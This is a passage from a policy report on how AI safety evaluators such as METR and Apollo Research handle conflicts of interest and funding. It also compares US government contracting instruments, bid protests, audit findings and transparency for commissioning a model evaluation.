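Safety organisations disagree about whether taking a developer's money harms or helps their independence. METR tries to avoid such funding. It says on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", and *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations from employees of leading AI companies. METR seems to have tightened its rule on employees, because its founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, once said it was open to such donations within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

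One such incentive is free use of the developers' models. METR describes the free tokens it receives as significant, and uses them for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, and Apollo generally asks clients for "fair market value". It refuses work where payment is "contingent upon the outcome" and, outside the evaluation contracts, accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a developer cannot work on that developer's evaluation. Since becoming a public benefit corporation, Apollo has also had investors to satisfy. It has reserved board seats for directors who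 are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. Some of its research still has philanthropic support.

Apollo has a reasonable argument. An accountant who charges a client the ordinary fee may be less beholden than one who works for favours, and outsiders can assess a stated price more easily than free access. But the policy does not remove the evaluator's interest in being hired again.

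Other groups fall between the two. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and desks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropy "to ensure our continued independence". Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, works for both AI companies and government. Its *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic and consultations for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Epoch does not lobby. A contracting officer could use the list to find its possible conflicts in a few minutes, which most organisations do not make possible.

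RAND, the American research institute whose European arm works for UK AISI, has traditionally received most of its income from federal agencies, and it runs several FFRDCs for the Pentagon. It also uses donations and its own funds for research that no client has commissioned. A large institute can protect some of its researchers this way even when a sponsor is unhappy, but a nonprofit with one project and one funder cannot.

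### The argument over public money

Supporters of public funding argue that it frees evaluators from the companies they examine, because an agency has less interest than a developer in a flattering result. Public money can also pay for work on subjects that developers would rather avoid. The European AI Office, for instance, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

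Government funding can replace a developer's money, but an evaluator still needs access to the developer's models. For the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR does not take money from these companies, but it could not have tested those models without their consent. A government grant would not have changed that. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access might, and so might an agency that shared its own access to the models.

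Critics reply that public money only replaces one funder with another. The US government has renamed its AI testing centre twice since 2024, removed one of the centre's directors after four days, and ended many research grants because its priorities changed. An evaluator that depends on such a client may propose only the projects it expects officials to like, such as tests of Chinese models or cyberattacks, even if nobody ever orders it to change its findings. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a study that nobody proposed has no redactions to disclose.

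Both arguments are right about the risk they describe, but the share of income probably matters more than the type of funder. If a nonprofit with an annual income of $2 million loses a $300,000 grant, it loses 15% of its income and may be able to cover the gap from reserves. If the same grant made up 60% of its income, it would probably have to lay off staff, and its director would know that before criticising the agency. Funding from several governments is also safer than funding from one. METR's funders include UK AISI, and its European contract provides a small part of its income, but it lists no American agency as a funder. It can therefore criticise the US government without risking a grant, though the US government has also done little to support its work.

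## How speed trades against accountability

A losing bidder for an ordinary federal contract can make the agency defend its choice within about three months. A group that bids unsuccessfully for an OT may first have to persuade a judge that a court can hear its case, and a group that an agency never considered for an MOU has nowhere to complain. The instruments that let an agency start soonest tend to leave rivals, auditors and the public with the least information. One exception is a new FFRDC, which takes longer to set up than any other instrument but can then receive work from its sponsor for years without a competition.

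### Who can challenge an award

A bidder that thinks an agency broke the rules of a competition can protest to GAO. If it files in time, usually within ten days of the award, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until GAO decides, though officials can override this when the work is urgent. GAO has 100 days to decide and can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, GAO met its deadline in every case, and no agency failed to carry out a recommendation in full. GAO had extended the deadlines in 249 of those cases to match the delay from a 43-day government shutdown. Another lapse in funding after 11 December could delay cases in the same way if it affects GAO's own budget.

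NIST took about 16 weeks to go from a posted request to its five chemical and biological agreements. A protest that ran to the 100-day limit would have nearly doubled that, to about 30 weeks. Protests are also expensive for small groups. A hundred hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour costs $60,000, although GAO can recommend that the agency reimburse a protester that wins.

Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest. A safety organisation that thinks the winning bidder's test is far too easy cannot protest unless it also sought the work. Protests therefore protect competitors, and they protect the public only when a competitor's complaint also serves the public interest.

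A company also generally cannot protest a civilian agency's order under an existing contract with several holders unless the order exceeds $10 million. NIST's order for cyber tests from Analygence, worth up to about $2.1 million, was well below that limit. The limit probably does not apply to orders under a BOA, because each order is a separate contract. GAO does not normally hear complaints about who received a grant, a CRADA or a subcontract, but it will consider a complaint that an agency used a grant or a CRADA when it should have used a procurement contract.

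### Protests against other transactions

GAO takes much the same approach to OTs. It will examine whether an agency had the legal power to use an OT, but it will not decide whether the agency picked the right winner, because an OT is not a procurement contract. PubKGroup's *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award* describes a company that protested even though it accepted that GAO might have no jurisdiction.

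Oracle used that opening in 2018 to challenge an Army award to REAN Cloud, a cloud-computing company. The Army had given REAN a prototype OT to help move a military command's software to the cloud. That February, it awarded REAN a production OT worth up to $950 million without a new competition, and the Pentagon cut the figure to $65 million the following month. Oracle had not bid for the prototype, but it argued that it would have competed for work on that scale. In *Oracle America*, GAO agreed that the Army had exceeded its authority, both because the prototype agreement did not provide for follow-on production and because REAN had not finished the prototype, since a task the Army had added was still incomplete.

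Congress has since relaxed the rules on giving notice of a follow-on, but the participants must still complete the prototype. A nonprofit that hopes a $300,000 pilot will lead to years of work should therefore make sure its agreement mentions the follow-on and defines exactly when the pilot is complete. Otherwise a rival could get the larger award overturned.

The other forum is the Court of Federal Claims, which can hear bid protests connected with a "procurement or a proposed procurement". Its judges disagree about whether that phrase covers OTs. In 2019 the court dismissed SpaceX's challenge to three Air Force OTs for launch services, according to Jones Day's *Court of Federal Claims Finds No Jurisdiction Over SpaceX's OTA Protest* (2019). In 2022 another judge accepted a case about power units for Army helicopters because, according to PubKGroup's summary, the OT was part of how the Army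 worked out what it needed to buy and was therefore connected to a possible procurement. Taft's *COFC Confirms Its Jurisdiction Over Protests of OTA Solicitations for Follow-On Production* reports a later ruling that the court can also review follow-on production under an OT. In February 2025, in a case Raytheon brought, a judge declared the court the "de facto forum" for protests about defence OTs.

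Four months later, a colleague took a narrower view. In *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States*, Hertling (2025) held that the court could not review how the Army had run the prototype stage of a project to merge five business software systems. Telesto alleged that its rival Accenture had faked part of a demonstration, but the judge would have rejected the complaint on the evidence in any case. He did accept jurisdiction over whether a nontraditional defence contractor was participating to a significant extent, as the prototype statute requires, and found that the Army had complied. A nonprofit research institution can also meet this requirement, so a rival could presumably sue if a large company named a safety nonprofit as a participant but gave it little to do.

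The *Telesto* ruling does not bind other judges, as WilmerHale's *The Telesto Decision* (2025) points out, and Hertling himself asked Congress and the appeals court to settle the matter. Solosky and McCarty (2026) report in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* that companies are already challenging OTs more often as agencies use them more.

In 2026 the Navy gave companies 22 days to propose a medium-sized uncrewed vessel, and on 1 June it selected seven companies for sea trials. Saildrone, which operates a large fleet of uncrewed vessels, says it learned from a news article that it had been rejected, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy* (2026). Saildrone and another rejected company, Blue Water Autonomy, sued in July.

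By early November, Judge Philip Hadji had ruled for Saildrone, finding that the Navy had treated the company differently from its competitors and ordering a new evaluation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN’s New Procurement Evaluation Program* (2026). Until the Navy completes that evaluation, it cannot commit more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* (2026) describes the ruling in the other company's case as the court's broadest claim yet to jurisdiction over OTs.

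Critics of these rulings fear that protests will slow down OTs, which are meant to give the Pentagon speed. The Navy case gives that fear only limited support. The sea trials went ahead, the Navy placed initial orders for 30 vessels in September, and the judge left most of the money available. The case also shows why a fast process needs some check, since the Navy dropped two of its three reasons for rejecting Saildrone after the company sued. But few safety nonprofits could afford such a lawsuit.

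A nonprofit that lost a competition for an OT would probably have the best chance of a hearing if the agency planned to buy the finished test. An OT for pure research, with no planned purchase, may still be outside the court's jurisdiction. The recent cases also concern the Pentagon's statutes, so they do not settle whether anyone could challenge an OT from NIST.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon's spending through OTs has grown faster than its ability to track the money. The department committed $1.8 billion to prototype and production OTs in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Over the four years to 2024 the total was $62.9 billion, 90% of it for prototypes.

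Half of the prototype money went through consortia. The records list $15.5 billion under Advanced Technology International, which manages several consortia and passed most of the money on to their members. In 2021 GAO recommended that the department track which members do the work, and the federal contract database gained fields for this in 2022. Yet 395 of the 2,431 relevant records for fiscal 2023 and 2024, or 16%, still named the manager as the organisation doing the work. This is partly because, when an official adds a project by modifying an existing agreement, the database copies in the original details and doesn't let the official enter the new organisation's name. A nonprofit could therefore do $600,000 of AI testing under such an agreement without appearing in the database.

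The department also cannot tell how often prototypes lead to production. Its report to Congress for fiscal 2023 listed 48 ordinary production contracts that had grown out of prototype OTs, but GAO found that only seven were ordinary contracts. The error arose because officials had accidentally left a field out of their data request. About 94% of the money went to OTs with reported significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but the department does not know how much those contractors received.

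GAO made two recommendations, and the department accepted both. One was to systematically track ordinary production contracts that result from prototype OTs. GAO adds that the Pentagon's inspector general had also found that poor data limited what the department knew about its OTs. In 2024, Congress ordered a process for tracking awards to newcomers, which was due by December 2025.

These are mostly failures of record-keeping. GAO did not find that OTs produce worse technology than ordinary contracts, and it recorded some gains in speed. Space Force officials said that an OT for missile-warning software cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five. But ten of the 18 weapons programmes GAO examined had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for production. Officials said that ordinary contracts let them see more of a contractor's costs and reduce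 the risk of overpaying.

A quick award does not guarantee quick delivery. In 2018 the Pentagon used a prototype OT to start building a new computer system for federal background investigations, on which security clearances depend. It planned to have the system fully working in 2019, but the system ran late. In 2021 the responsible agency awarded a production OT, and by April 2025 it had committed $324 million under that agreement.

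The records for ordinary contracts also have faults. MeriTalk reports that GAO reviewed the contract-data reports of 24 large agencies and found that none met all the official requirements. Still, auditors have clearer access to ordinary contracts. The Pentagon's prototype statute generally guarantees GAO access to a participant's records only when the payments exceed $5 million, and most work with a safety nonprofit would fall well below that amount.

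### What the public can learn

Outsiders can learn more about a competed contract than about any other kind. NIST published its first notice about the chemical and biological tests on 2 April 2025, nearly three weeks before the request itself, so even groups that did not bid could see what the government wanted. The day after the award, NIST published the winners' names and addresses, the ceiling, the dates and the purchasing procedure. The online form lists only Battelle as the winner, and the other four appear in the description below it, where a simple search by supplier might miss them. The notice does not include what any organisation would charge. Outsiders could find SecureBio's later order only through spending records.

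The record for an OT has less detail. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's defence award shows the amount, the dates and a two-sentence description. It lists the award as competed but gives the number of bidders as "Not Applicable", so a reader cannot tell whether anyone else bid.

Agencies need not publish their CRADAs, and NIST's announcements of them describe the purpose but leave out most of the terms. An MOU may not be public at all unless one side issues a press release. A Freedom of Information Act request works only if the requester knows or guesses that the document exists, and the agency may remove commercial information before releasing it. Subcontracts are partly public. Main contractors must report most of their direct subcontracts above a small threshold, but the report shows little beyond the name, the amount and a brief description, and classified work is exempt.

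An agency could reduce this gap at very little cost by publishing a list of its unpaid agreements, with each partner's name, the subject and the end date. The list would reveal no trade secrets, but it would let a rival group see that an agency had worked with the same evaluator for three years without considering anyone else.

### One biological test under five instruments

Suppose an agency asks a nonprofit with 20 staff and an annual income of $4 million to build a test of whether AI models help people make dangerous viruses. The work will cost $600,000. The nonprofit will run the test on a developer's unreleased model, and part of the results will be classified.

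To keep the comparison simple, we assume that the agency's cleared staff add the secret questions and run them. The nonprofit can therefore start without a clearance, but it never sees the scores on those questions. The developer has to agree to lend the model under every instrument, since none of them can compel it to. All times in the table are estimates.

| Instrument | Who pays | Time to start (estimates) | What the nonprofit may publish | Who owns the test | How it ends |
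|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU | The nonprofit's donors | 1 to 2 months to sign, longer to raise the money | Its unclassified results, unless a separate confidentiality agreement forbids it | The nonprofit | Either side leaves, usually without penalty |
| CRADA | The nonprofit's donors, with staff or facilities from the agency | 3 to 6 months | What the parties agree; the laboratory can protect some results for up to five years | The nonprofit keeps what it brings; the agreement should settle joint work | On notice, perhaps 30 days |
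| BOA order | The agency | About 9 weeks for an existing holder, about 25 for a newcomer | Its unclassified results, unless the order provides otherwise | The nonprofit, but the government normally has unlimited rights in the new data | On delivery, or earlier if the agency terminates for convenience |
| OT | The agency, usually by milestone | 3 to 6 months | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whatever the parties negotiate | On completion, or after a missed milestone |
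| FFRDC subcontract | The agency, through the centre | 2 to 4 months at an existing centre, about 19 to 21 at a new one | What the centre and its sponsor approve | Depends on the subcontract, with broad rights for the government | When the work or the sponsor's money ends |

The BOA estimates have the firmest basis. SecureBio's order took effect about nine weeks after NIST awarded the agreements and about 25 weeks after NIST posted the request. The $600,000 order would use a fifth of a ceiling like the one on NIST's BOAs, so the agency might not be able to place many more. The OT estimate adds negotiation time to the two to three months for selection implied by the Space Force's experience. A first OT at a small civilian agency could easily take longer.

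The estimate for a new centre is the 17 months that the Federation of American Scientists gives for founding the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, plus a few months for the subcontract. The centre would also charge for managing the work. If it kept 10% of a fixed $600,000 budget (the 10% is a guess), the nonprofit would receive $540,000 and would have to make the test smaller or find the other $60,000. The figures for signing an MOU or a CRADA are the least reliable, because agencies seldom disclose when negotiations began.

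On these estimates, the MOU is the quickest to sign but may not be the quickest to produce a test, because the nonprofit would have to spend 15% of its annual income on the project, and a donor might take an estimated three to six months to approve that much. An agency with BOAs already in place could get the nonprofit working sooner, under an order that rivals could protest and that would appear in public records. Agencies can therefore partly avoid trading accountability for speed by holding an open competition before they need the work.

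If the nonprofit had to see the classified scores itself, getting clearance could take longer than any of the contracting. Anthropic waited 18 months for its clearance. In that case, a subcontract from an existing FFRDC looks more attractive, because the centre can sponsor the nonprofit for clearance, and the centre's own cleared staff can interpret the secret results while the nonprofit waits.

### Access under one agreement and pay under another

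None of the five gives the agency and the nonprofit everything they want. The BOA order pays for the test but does not help obtain the developer's model. The CRADA can set terms for sharing the model and protect the developer's secrets from information requests, but the nonprofit has to find $600,000 itself.

The agency could use both a CRADA and a BOA order. Under the CRADA, the agency, the nonprofit and the developer would agree how the nonprofit may use the model, who may see the results and when the nonprofit may publish. Under the separate BOA order, the agency would pay the nonprofit $600,000 to write the questions, have experts check them and report the unclassified scores. To keep the two apart, the nonprofit would need separate accounts and work descriptions for each agreement.

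If the agency signs the CRADA before awarding the paid order, the nonprofit may learn things about the model and the agency's concerns that help it win the order, and a rival could protest that the competition was unfair. The agency can avoid most of this risk by competing the order first and offering the CRADA to the winner. If the two negotiations overlap, both agreements might be in place within three to six months (again an estimate), no longer than the CRADA alone would take.

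That arrangement works better for this case than any single instrument because the nonprofit is paid, rivals had a chance to compete, the public can see the price, and the developer has a statutory promise of secrecy. Its weakness is that either agreement can end without the other. If the developer withdraws from the CRADA after four months, the nonprofit still has a paid order for a test but no unreleased model to run it on. If the agency cancels the order when the work is half done, the nonprofit would receive about $300,000 plus some closing costs and would still be bound by confidentiality under the CRADA.

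The nonprofit can limit the damage by asking for an order that ties most of the money to delivering a sound set of questions, since it controls that step, and only a small final payment to running them. The order could also name a substitute, such as an open-weight model, in case the developer pulls out. The agency would then still get a working test, though not an answer about the model it originally wanted to test.
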